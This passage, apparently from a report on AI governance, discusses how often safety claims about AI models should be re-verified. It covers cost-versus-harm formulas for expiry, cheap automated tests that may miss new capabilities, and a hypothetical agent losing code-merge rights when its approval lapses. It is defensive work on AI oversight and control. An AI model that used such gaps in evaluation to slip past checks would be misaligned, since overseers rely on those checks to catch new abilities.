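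These costs alone don't justify long intervals between checks. In the square-root formula for expiry dates, a check that costs 100 times as much should run a tenth as often, but a harm 100 times as large cancels that out. For severe harms, the size of the loss and the rate at which claims become false are too uncertain for the formula to give a reliable number of days.

A company can save work by running short automated tests on every version and repeating the full assessment only after a material change. The EU Code and Google's framework both allow this. But if the short tests miss a new ability, the company won't run the full assessment that might have found it. As with the random reruns of data pipelines, the company could fully assess some versions that passed the short tests, to learn how often those tests miss something.

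The consequences of a claim expiring also matter. Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports do not restrict a model if the next report is late, so people can keep using the model based on the old report. When its claim expired, RobotCorp's agent would lose its merge rights but could still propose code for people to review and merge. This would disrupt the company's work less than switching the agent off, so managers would have less reason to extend an old approval without a new check.
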